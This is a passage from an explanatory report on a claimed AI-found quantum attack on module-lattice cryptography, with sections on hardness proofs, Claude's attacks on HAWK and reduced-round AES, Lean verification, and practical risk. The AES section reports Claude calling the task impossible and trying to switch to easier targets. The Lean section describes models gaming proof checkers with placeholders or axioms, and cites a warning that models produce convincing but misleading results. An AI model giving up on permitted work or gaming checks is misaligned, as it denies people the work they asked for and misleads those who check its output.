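NewHope, the direct predecessor of Kyber, used rank one. Kyber's designers responded to the advances against rank one by moving to higher ranks. Their 2017 documentation cited those advances and described the higher ranks as having "somewhat reduced structure". In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether attacks would remain confined to rank one. Anthropic's theorem extends to higher ranks, but each extra block makes the attack much harder, so the designers' choice does provide real protection.

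*On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, a paper from February 2026, had already claimed a smaller advance at the sizes in use, saving a few bits in attacks on ML-KEM by using its module structure, according to the cr.yp.to blog. Each bit saved halves the attacker's work, so a few bits matter little against a target of 2^128 or more. But the claim challenges Kyber's official security analysis, which treated Module-LWE as plain LWE on the grounds that the best known attacks didn't use the structure.

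### Attacks on all lattices

In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) claimed to have found an attack that larger keys would not have stopped. The algorithm did not use algebraic structure and applied to plain LWE, provided that the modulus exceeded the errors by a certain power of *n*. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson judged that, because of this condition, the result would not quite break the main lattice systems even if it was correct, though it would make them more precarious. Chen soon withdrew the claim.

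In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about hidden symmetry. The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* explained that earlier work had connected that problem to several hard lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, a flaw that no repair to Simon's analysis could fix.

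These failures are weak evidence that lattice problems are hard, but they show that structure is only one possible source of weakness. This has always complicated the case for using keys thirteen times as large.

### What the hardness proofs guarantee

The designers of structured schemes could answer their critics by pointing to the schemes' efficiency and to theorems that tie the security of random keys to the difficulty of lattice problems in general.

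Such a theorem is called a reduction. A reduction from problem P to problem Q is a method of solving P using any solver for Q. If P is hard, Q must be hard too, because an easy way to solve Q would give an easy way to solve P. The theorems behind LWE are reductions from the worst case to the average case. They show that anyone who could solve random instances of LWE could also solve certain problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. A designer who picks keys at random therefore doesn't need to worry that they come from an unusually easy family.

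These theorems involve several lattice problems. *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* distinguishes the shortest-vector problem (SVP), which is to find a shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, from GapSVP, which is only to decide whether that vector's length is above or below a threshold. Cryptographers use approximate versions. With an approximation factor of 100, a GapSVP solver must distinguish lattices whose shortest vector has length at most 1 from those whose shortest vector is longer than 100, and may give either answer for lattices in between. A larger factor makes the problem easier. The shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) is to find as many short, linearly independent vectors as the lattice has dimensions.

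Oded Regev proved the founding theorem in 2005, showing that an efficient LWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice (*On Lattices, Learning with Errors*, 2024 version, now online). LWE is therefore hard if no quantum computer can efficiently approximate GapSVP and SIVP. Regev acknowledged that the only evidence for this condition was that nobody had found an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems.

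Peikert (2009), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem*, removed the need for a quantum computer from the argument, but his reduction from ordinary GapSVP requires a modulus of at least 2^(*n*/2), which has 151 digits when *n* = 1,000. For smaller moduli, he had to start from a less familiar variant of GapSVP.

In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for Ring-LWE, a structured version of LWE, assuming that worst-case problems on ideal lattices are hard. Bernstein argues that no expert would now rely on that assumption, though he says Ring-LWE may still be strong. The proofs for Module-LWE start from problems on module lattices, which generalize ideal lattices. According to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a long Chinese account of the release, Anthropic's main paper also solves approximate shortest-vector problems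 on module lattices of small rank. The reductions remain correct, but the problems they start from now look much easier for a quantum computer when the rank is fixed.

Even where the premise holds, the theorems guarantee little about keys of practical size. Bernstein points to a 2023 paper by Joel Gärtner, who wrote out a complete proof for plain LWE and tried to make it work in as small a dimension as possible. The smallest dimension he reached was still above 10,000. ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024, and FrodoKEM's is 1,344.

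The proofs also guarantee less hardness for LWE than the underlying lattice problem is believed to have. Suppose a reduction has to run the LWE solver 2^60 times to solve a lattice problem that is believed to take 2^140 steps. The theorem then excludes only LWE solvers that need fewer than 2^80 steps. *Concrete analysis of approximate ideal-SIVP to decision ring-LWE reduction*, by Palash Sarkar and others, found a loss in the ideal-lattice proof so great that no meaningful guarantee remained.

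Cryptographers also cannot rely on NP-hardness, the usual sign that a problem is difficult in the worst case. Finding the shortest independent vectors is NP-hard, but Liu notes in *On Basing Search SIVP on NP-Hardness* that the problem is unlikely to stay NP-hard once the approximation factor reaches about √*n*, and the best constructions need a factor of about *n*.

Bernstein's strongest point is that a problem's random instances can be as hard as its worst ones even when all of them are easy. Elliptic curves have this equivalence between random and worst instances in a purer form than lattices do. An attacker can find the secret number behind any particular point by adding a random multiple of the base point, solving the resulting random instance, and subtracting the random number. This didn't make elliptic curves safe from Shor's algorithm. A worst-case reduction usefully protects against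 a bad choice of instances, but it doesn't establish how hard the worst instances are.

### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of ML-KEM have cited the record of known attacks as well as proofs. Shortly before Bernstein's post, one of them argued that no known attack on module lattices of rank two or more did better than generic lattice reduction at the standard's parameters. That claim is no longer strictly true if the February paper is right, but it still fairly describes the scale of what attacks have achieved, even with the new algorithm.

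Bernstein's criticism extends beyond algebraic structure and includes FrodoKEM. He found that if senders encrypt 2^40 messages to one FrodoKEM-640 key, a large attack that is feasible today can decrypt one of them. This disproved one of FrodoKEM's official security claims, and its designers revised the scheme and renamed the old version "ephemeral FrodoKEM". He also lists three rounds of emergency patches to Kyber's reference software for timing leaks. He recommends keeping elliptic curves alongside any post-quantum method. He isn't neutral either, since he helped create NTRU Prime, a rival lattice scheme designed to avoid cyclotomic rings.

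Critics predicted that quantum attackers could use the algebra's symmetry, and they now can, even at ranks above one. The defenders' practical claim still stands, because nobody has shown that the algebra gives a large advantage against a real key.

### The three companion papers

Anthropic's other three papers contain theorems of the same family as Regev's, for lattices without special structure. 每日天使 lists their titles with a one-line description of each.

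*Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP* shows that someone who could solve LWE could use a quantum computer to find short vectors in lattices generally. Older theorems linked LWE to GapSVP and SIVP, but when most people call lattices hard, they mean that short vectors are hard to find. Being able to tell how long the shortest vector is does not obviously help anyone find it. Stephens-Davidowitz (2015), in *Search-to-Decision Reductions for Lattice Problems with Approximation Factors (Slightly) Greater Than One*, had connected the two problems, but only for a GapSVP solver whose factor is at most 1 + O(log *n*/*n*), which is about 1.01 at *n* = 1,000 if the constant is one. Cryptography works with factors in the hundreds or more. The paper also covers SIS, the short integer solution problem, which is to find a combination of random vectors, with small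 whole-number multipliers, that adds up to zero modulo some number. Hash functions and signatures use SIS much as encryption uses LWE.

The next paper, whose title begins *A converse of the dual attack*, concludes that for quantum computers SIVP and LWE are equivalent when the errors are small compared with the modulus. The dual attack is a standard way of recognising LWE data. It combines the equations using small multipliers that cancel the secret and leave only a mixture of the errors. In the earlier toy example, the first equation minus four times the second and three times the third cancels the secret, and the same combination of the published answers gives 5, which comes entirely from the errors. These small multipliers are short vectors in a related lattice, so anyone who can find short vectors can attack LWE. The converse is that anyone who can attack LWE can find short vectors, so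 a quantum attack on LWE with such small errors would also solve the underlying lattice problem.

*Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically* returns to Peikert's 2009 question. It constructs an encryption scheme that is secure if GapSVP is hard for an approximation factor of about *n*, and its proof needs no quantum computer. In Regev's and Peikert's theorems, the factor is about *n* divided by the relative size of the errors. Decryption requires that size to be well below one, so the factor is well above *n*. GapSVP is harder for smaller factors, so the new scheme relies on a safer assumption.

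These theorems raise confidence that LWE is hard, though none of them proves that any lattice problem is. Researchers have spent decades looking for a fast way to find short vectors in general lattices without success. Each new reduction makes that record stronger evidence that LWE is hard, because a fast attack on LWE would also solve the older problem. A successful attack would therefore affect more than LWE. In 2024, Chen claimed an algorithm for LWE and used Regev's theorem to extend the claim to every lattice.

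CIRG bases its favourable view of unstructured systems on these theorems and on Anthropic's failure to find a better attack. The theorems describe what happens as the dimension grows, and unless their reductions are far tighter than Gärtner's, they guarantee nothing about FrodoKEM at dimension 976. Anyone who discounts the main paper because it concerns only enormous lattices has the same reason to discount these theorems.

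### Anthropic's two conclusions

News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and sees the results as a limited sign that researchers could find more weaknesses. According to 每日天使, Anthropic nevertheless ranks both standards among the strongest public-key methods on offer.

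The statements are compatible because one is a forecast and the other compares what people can use today. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in polynomial time, on machines that engineers are already trying to build. The new algorithm needs more than 2^1000 operations, and it would weaken ML-KEM in practice only if it improved enough to need fewer than the existing attacks. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. Peikert, a member of the panel, called the gap between the asymptotic and concrete results unsettling and largely new to cryptography.

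The ranking is harder to justify once the less efficient alternatives are considered. At practical sizes, the best attacks on FrodoKEM are essentially the same as those on ML-KEM, and FrodoKEM has no symmetry that a future algorithm could use. For signatures, NIST has already standardised SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. A user who can accept the extra bytes could reasonably trust either alternative more.

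But security estimates for unstructured lattices have also needed correction. The 2010 paper on which FrodoKEM is modelled proposed dimension 256 and estimated that breaking it would take about 2^150 operations. Later papers each reduced the work of generic attacks by a few bits, and FrodoKEM's smallest version now uses dimension 640. According to the cr.yp.to blog, two more such speed-ups appeared in late 2025, and they affect both ML-KEM and FrodoKEM.

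Bernstein's preferred safeguard is an added elliptic-curve layer. It helps against software bugs but not against a quantum attack on the structure of ML-KEM, because the same quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve layer with Shor's algorithm. To protect against such an attack, the second layer would have to be another post-quantum method, built on different mathematics.

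## How Claude found the results and how they were checked

Anthropic has said little about how it obtained the November results. Otto reports that the company used unreleased Claude models in an effort to test what its AI systems can do. According to *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026), an internal research version of Claude discovered the mathematics and AI models then wrote formal proofs for a computer to check.

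The human contribution is less clear. Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, obtained a copy of the result just before publication. He said it "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude" (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). This was an outsider's impression, and "prompting" could mean anything from asking one question to spending months choosing problems, discarding failures and steering the model towards promising ideas.

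Accounts published by early December leave out how long the search took, what it cost, how many attempts failed and what the researchers typed. A success on the first run would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability than one success in a thousand runs, and the cost affects who else could afford to repeat the work. CIRG asked AI companies to publish this kind of record, covering what they tried and how much effort they spent.

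Anthropic did publish such a record for two earlier results. On 28 July 2026 it announced attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, both found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the costs, the working time and some of the prompts. The November work used a different model and produced a different kind of result, so it may have gone differently.

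### The attack on HAWK

In 2022 NIST called for more signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation or reflection that makes one lattice coincide with another. On squared paper, you could turn one grid by eye until it matched another. Nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions, when each lattice is described only by a list of long arrows.

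The attack uses an automorphism, which is a rotation or reflection that maps a lattice onto itself. Every lattice has a trivial one that reverses all its vectors. Some lattices have others. A square grid, for example, also looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a nontrivial automorphism of HAWK's lattice would make it possible to attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently. Claude found one that speeds up the search for the private key.

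Anthropic published its estimate for the smallest version, HAWK-256, in its own account. It announced the estimates for the larger versions on NIST's public forum the same day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

| Version | Earlier cost estimate | Estimate after the attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^26, or about 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | 2^42, or about 4 trillion |
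| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates | 2^106 |

The attack on HAWK-512 takes 2^108 gates, or elementary logical operations in a circuit. HAWK's designers meant HAWK-512 to be as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys, each of which takes many gates to test. HAWK-512 therefore falls well short of its security target, although an attack of that size is still impractical. The attack also remains exponential, so larger keys would restore the lost security. But Anthropic estimated that the keys would have to double in size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The attack doesn't extend to the other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

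One Anthropic researcher worked on HAWK with Claude over a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. Several copies of Claude worked together as agents in an isolated environment, with published papers, the programming language Python and the mathematics software Sage. They began with a long review of the literature, then combined mathematical reasoning with experiments. The human input was mostly project management, such as advice on how to track ideas or which software libraries to use.

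The central idea came from two agents. One rejected it too early as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until both concluded that the attack was effective. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and in July it released code that outsiders could run to recover a private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version. The Hacker News notes that the code can also generate new HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them, which rules out a demonstration that works only on a specially chosen key.

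HAWK's designers soon withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition. They confirmed in their withdrawal statement on the forum that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a key. The block size is the size of the part of the lattice that an attacker must search at one time. The halving agrees with Anthropic's summary that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. The exponents in the gate estimates fall by less, about 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024.

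Candidates often fail late in these competitions. Anthropic notes that during the process that produced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, an attack broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. HAWK's case was unusual because a model did most of the work of finding the flaw, directed by someone outside the specialty.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 encrypts a block of data by applying the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Claude improved the best attack on seven rounds. The attack doesn't threaten real traffic, both because the full cipher has three more rounds and because the attacker would first need the encryptions of 2^105 inputs of their choosing under the same unknown key.

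The earlier attack stores a large table of intermediate results and then looks for matches in it. At one stage the attacker has to try all 256 possibilities for an unknown value and look each one up. Claude devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same whichever possibility is correct, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, which would have cancelled part of the gain, but Claude also found savings elsewhere. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures running time.

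The first runs produced nothing. Claude wrote that AES was too well studied to attack, calling it "the most-studied block cipher in existence" in one message. The researcher replied that the models tended to assume the task was impossible and needed a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its working setup with instructions to look for new ideas, and made some progress on six-round AES. The researcher asked why it was not trying seven rounds.

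Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages. The researcher first objected that Claude was still trying simple attacks, then refused its proposal to switch to another cipher, and finally asked again for "proper research" instead of easy gains. Three days later Claude had the main idea, and after a few more days it had refined the attack into its published form. The work took a total of a billion output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) and again cost about $100,000.

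Anthropic calls the discovery fully autonomous in one place and almost entirely autonomous in another. That is a fair description of where the ideas came from, since none of the researcher's messages contained any mathematics. But the researcher chose the target, raised it from six rounds to seven, and twice refused to let the model settle for something easier. These are the kind of decisions a doctoral supervisor makes, and without them the project would have ended after its first runs.

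Checking the result took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that Claude had developed in a week, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate it and write the paper. They could not check the attack by running it, as they could with the attack on HAWK. Anthropic also reported an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The company was much more confident in this attack, despite having studied it for less time, because it recovers randomly chosen keys on a desktop computer.

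Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) draws the same distinction. Anyone can run the code for a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, and see whether it recovers keys. But checking a modest speed-up of an impractical attack takes careful reading, and Green warns that models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. He suggests that formal proofs can help in these cases, if the theorem is stated correctly.

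The main November result is even harder to test by experiment than the AES attack. Nobody can run it to recover a key without a large quantum computer, so confidence in it has to come from the proof.

### What Lean checks

Anthropic released the four papers with proofs written in Lean 4, the current version of a language for stating and checking mathematics. Mathematicians using Lean write every definition, theorem and proof step in formal notation. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

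A proof in Lean needs far more detail than one in an ordinary paper. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that human authors skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, whereas Lean requires every step and has only a tiny fraction of mathematics available to build on. So few research papers used to come with formal proofs. AI models now do much of this work, and according to Faisal they wrote the November proofs, which cover 132 main theorems across the four papers.

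This kind of checking rules out the error that invalidated Chen's 2024 quantum attack on lattices. Lean would have required Chen to prove that his quantum state was periodic before using that claim, and its kernel would have rejected the attempted proof.

Lean can accept a file even if a theorem in it hasn't been fully proved. Someone writing a proof can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Lean will give a warning but still accept the file. They can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an unsuitable axiom could assume the result that was supposed to be proved. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. A fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, is harder to spot but much rarer.

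These possibilities matter more when a model writes the code, because training can reward a model for getting a file accepted by any means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should run some tests on AI-written code first. It appeared on 12 November, before the lattice papers, and discussed the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI had released the previous month. About 45% of those came with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run the tests systematically. The code is still worth having. Three of OpenAI's papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had been formalized.

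### Whether the formal statements match the papers

After Lean accepts a proof, people still need to read the theorem to check that it is the one intended. Some of Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if both are natural numbers. A formula copied from a paper without attention to such conventions may be a correct theorem about something slightly different. Larger differences arise when an author proves only a special case, or defines a concept in a way that makes the proof easier.

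In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic proof for differences of this kind. He had one AI agent compare selected parts of the published papers with the Lean code and a second agent challenge its findings. Some intermediate results in the code covered only the curves the proof needed, while the papers treated more general ones. Others used different definitions or gave only an abstract description of a construction. None of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error in the papers or the code.

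For Fermat's Last Theorem, these differences hardly affect the conclusion. The final statement takes only a few lines and uses only whole numbers, powers and addition, so a reader can confirm its meaning in a minute. If Lean accepts the proof, the intermediate steps are sufficient, whatever form they took.

The lattice papers require more work from a reader, partly because they have 132 main theorems instead of one. A theorem about a quantum algorithm for module lattices also depends on what counts as a quantum algorithm, how its running time is measured, and which lattices, ranks and error sizes the statement allows. If any of these definitions differs between the paper and the formal version, part of the published theorem could lack a formal proof, even though the formal version would still be correct.

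Anthropic's repository lists the places where the formalization differs from the papers. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo cites this list as a reason for caution in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a short post on a blog about technology and public trust. He writes that formal correctness does not prove that the Lean theorems are equivalent to every claim in the papers. Where a published theorem goes further than its formal counterpart, the extra part depends on the written argument, as in ordinary mathematics.

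Reviewers can use such a list of departures to decide which passages to read most closely. Replacing a definition with an equivalent one changes nothing, but narrowing the range of ranks or moduli could change which versions of Module-LWE the checked theorem covers. A departure in how the code counts quantum operations could affect the running time, which is the main point of the paper.

DeMillo has long been sceptical of formal verification. He keeps a running record of exaggerated claims for it on his blog, where he also discusses NASA's SIFT project of the 1980s. An independent review of that project found that the verifiers had not shown all they had promised. In the case of the lattice papers, his main complaint is about news coverage that described the development as cracking advanced encryption. He does not dispute the theorems or the result of checking them in Lean.

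### Theorems and cost estimates

DeMillo also distinguishes the theorem from a practical ability to break encryption, which checking the proof in Lean wouldn't establish. A theorem about quasi-polynomial time typically doesn't specify the constant *C* in *n*^(*C* log *n*). At *n* = 256, the bound is 2^64 steps if *C* is 1, which a very well-funded attacker might manage on ordinary computers, and 2^1024 if *C* is 16. Lean would accept a proof of the theorem in either case.

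Mathematicians could also state and check a theorem with explicit constants, but it would give only an upper limit on the number of steps the attack needs. A better version of the algorithm might need far fewer, or a more careful analysis might show that the same version does. A formal proof that the attack works within a certain bound therefore can't establish that keys in use are safe from later improvements.

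CIRG estimated that the attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations on real keys. Its members used AI models to help optimise the algorithm and estimate the number of operations, under assumptions that favoured the attacker. The estimate relies on ordinary engineering judgement, as do the gate counts for HAWK-512. Even if they had overlooked a way to reduce the number of operations by a factor of a trillion, the attack would still take more than 2^960.

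### Outside readers

Several members of CIRG received drafts two weeks before publication, and the group discussed the results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026). The group's assessment doesn't describe a line-by-line reading of the proofs. The group seems to have focused on what the theorem would mean for deployed systems, which was more urgent and couldn't be settled with Lean.

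Otto reports that Anthropic published the papers so that other researchers could check the work. In the first days, those researchers commented more on the theorem's scope than on its correctness. Peikert, for example, commented on the rank, and Ryan on the modulus and the size of the errors.

In July Anthropic had predicted that models would produce results in this kind of research faster than people could validate them. Because of the Lean proofs, cryptographers no longer have to search every step of four long papers for a mistake like Chen's, and can concentrate on the definitions, the departures and the constants.

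## Why keys in use are not at risk from this attack

A new attack weakens a system only if it needs fewer computing resources than the attacks already known, because an attacker would otherwise use one of those. At the sizes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, Anthropic's algorithm needs far more resources than the known attacks do.

### The number of operations

CIRG estimated how many quantum operations it would take to attack ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The panel published a lower limit instead of an exact figure. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, it wrote, even 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, would be "far below" what the attack needs.

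The best earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512 use lattice reduction. CIRG calls them far beyond practical reach but doesn't estimate how many operations they take. The scheme's security target gives a rough idea, because breaking ML-KEM-512 is meant to be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key by trying all 2^128 possibilities. If testing each key takes 2^15 elementary operations, or about 33,000, the whole search takes 2^143. If the lattice-reduction attacks take about the same number, the new attack takes at least 2^857 times as many, a factor with 258 digits. The comparison would hardly change if the estimate for the older attacks were too high or too low by a factor of a few million.

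Shor's algorithm for breaking RSA is an example of a useful quantum attack. The best method for breaking RSA-2048 on ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses an estimate of 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, or about 2^31, for one run of Shor's algorithm on the same key. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. A run that goes correctly yields the factors more than 99% of the time.

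| Target and method | Type of computer | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048, best classical attack | ordinary | 2^112 |
| RSA-2048, Shor's algorithm | quantum | 2^31 |
| ML-KEM-512, at its security target | ordinary | 2^143 |
| ML-KEM-512, Anthropic's algorithm | quantum | far more than 2^1000 |

The kinds of operation counted differ slightly between rows, but the gaps are much too large for this to matter. A quantum computer reduces the exponent for breaking RSA-2048 by about 81, while an attacker who switched to the new algorithm against ML-KEM-512 would increase the exponent by more than 850.

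CIRG adds that a quantum computation takes far more resources than an ordinary one with a similar number of operations. One reason is that a quantum computer must constantly correct errors. Designers of superconducting machines often assume that each round of correction takes a microsecond. In that time, one core of an ordinary processor completes about 3,000 clock cycles.

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running times as longer than the life of the galaxy. A rough calculation shows that this greatly understates them. A quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 in one second, thousands of times faster than any design described below, would need about 2^944 years to perform 2^1000 operations. The galaxy is only about 2^34 years old. Even if the attacker had one such machine for every atom in the observable universe, and the machines could divide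 the work perfectly, they would still need about 2^678 years.

### The size of the machine

Several early reports said the obstacle was the size of the computer instead of the number of operations. Shortly before the release, three researchers who had seen the main paper spoke to NPR anonymously. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need at least 2^1000 qubits, and therefore more atoms than the observable universe contains. Later that day, CIRG published the same number as a count of operations.

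A minimum number of operations doesn't determine how many qubits an attack needs, because a quantum computer uses each qubit many times. The estimate for RSA-2048, for example, involves 2.7 billion Toffoli gates but only 6,190 error-corrected qubits. Since both reports use exactly 2^1000, NPR may have attached CIRG's number to the wrong unit.

The larger claim spread anyway. On 1 December the computer scientist Ben Recht wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that the algorithm needs a quantum computer "larger than the universe". He gave this as the meaning of "galactic", but the word refers to the size of the inputs, not of the computer.

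Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, gave NPR a more modest comparison, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes. He said the attack matters only in a world with "quantum computers larger than the Earth or more". The Earth contains about 2^166 atoms, so a machine of that size would be tiny compared with one that had 2^1000 qubits, though "or more" allows for a larger one. The published comments don't establish how big the machine would have to be, but none of them describes one that anybody could build.

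### Quantum computers today

Current quantum computers have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. These are the hardware units, and errors in them are frequent. A long calculation needs logical qubits, each of which combines several physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors. The 6,190 qubits in the RSA estimate are logical.

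The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the hardware. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* puts it at about 1,000 for noisy superconducting machines whose qubits connect only to their neighbours. Oratomic's design for neutral atoms, which can have many more connections, needs only three or four. This is one reason published estimates for breaking the same key differ so much.

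*The Pinnacle Architecture* (February 2026) proposed a more efficient form of error correction and estimated that a quantum computer using it could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits built to suppress bit-flips, which are errors that turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. In both designs, more qubits make the calculation faster.

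| Design | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Pinnacle | 400,000 | one day |
| Pinnacle | 1 million | eight hours |
| Cat qubits | about 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

The cat-qubit paper also estimates that at most 30,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in an hour.

The smallest figures depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. The cat-qubit calculation assumes that bit-flips never happen. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that Pinnacle requires each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that can't lie flat on a chip. Its error-correcting codes also lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. For attacks on elliptic curves, the paper describes a flat design with half a million qubits as better understood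 and probably easier to build than Pinnacle, even though Pinnacle would need fewer than 100,000.

Estimates that assume low error rates may also be too optimistic. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, using error rates measured on superconducting hardware. The median was about 4.6 times the usual estimate, and the upper end of the 90% range was about forty times the lower end.

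The date at which a quantum computer could break RSA is very uncertain. But even a machine that could break RSA-2048 could not use the new algorithm to break ML-KEM. Breaking RSA-2048 would require it to run reliably for a few billion operations. The new algorithm would need 2^1000 to break ML-KEM, which is about 2^969 times as many.

The number of operations the attack requires is a better reason for confidence in ML-KEM than the lack of a large quantum computer. That lack protects RSA today just as well, and ML-KEM is meant to keep data safe after such computers arrive, when the number of operations would still be an obstacle.

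### The fixed degree

The algorithm's advantage appears only at degrees far above the 256 that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, as Ryan notes.

A new method can be much faster than an old one for large inputs and still be useless for small ones. For example, suppose the old method takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log *n*)²), with logarithms to base 2. These running times are invented and don't describe real attacks. The table gives the exponents.

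| Degree *n* | Old method: *n*/2 | New method: 16 × (log *n*)² | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 1,024 | old |
| 512 | 256 | 1,296 | old |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,600 | old |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,304 | old |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,704 | new |

Each time *n* doubles, the old method's exponent also doubles, while the new method's exponent grows by only a few hundred. The new method is therefore faster when *n* is large enough, but at *n* = 256 it is slower by a factor of 2^896.

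The new method becomes faster than the old one when *n* is just under 4,800. At that size both methods need about 2^2390 steps, so neither could ever finish. When *n* is 8,192, the new method is faster by a factor of 2^1392 but still needs 2^2704 steps. A key of that size would be far less secure than its user expected, but nobody could break it. The new method is not both faster and feasible at any key size, because it takes at least 2^1024 steps once *n* is 256 or more.

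Adding blocks widens the gap. If the old method's exponent is half the total dimension and the new method's is multiplied by *k*², four blocks of degree 256 give an exponent of 512 for the old method and 16,384 for the new one.

FN-DSA instead gains security by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024. In the single-block table, this raises the old method's exponent from 256 to 512 and the new method's from 1,296 to 1,600. The new method gets relatively better, but the old one still needs far less computation, so it determines how secure the key is.

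All these results depend on the invented constant 16. If it were 2, the two methods would tie at *n* = 256 with 2^128 steps each. Experts who accept the same theorem can therefore still disagree about its importance.

### The dispute over practical significance

The experts largely agree that the work does not threaten today's encryption. Constantin reports that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai also said this, and that a US government source had described the work to *New Scientist* as theoretical. The experts disagree about whether the result matters at all and how much it could improve.

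Recht called the attack a "total nothing result" that shouldn't be a big deal even in theoretical cryptography. His main argument is that quantum computers don't exist. He writes that even the group that claimed to have factored 21 in 2026 had designed its circuit knowing that the answer was 3 × 7. He is among those who doubt that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer. He also points out that Shor published a practical kind of algorithm against RSA 32 years ago and no catastrophe followed.

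Recht's conclusion follows if you share his doubt about the hardware. But if that doubt is right, there was little reason to develop ML-KEM, since RSA and elliptic curves would remain safe. Governments and companies have decided not to take that chance. Shor's algorithm led them to start replacing most of the world's public-key cryptography long before anyone could run it on a real key, so it is a poor precedent for ignoring theoretical results.

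Recht also describes the target as "a very particular proposed post-quantum encryption scheme". This understates the scope of the theorem, which concerns a family of lattice problems related to several standards. ML-KEM is also well past the proposal stage.

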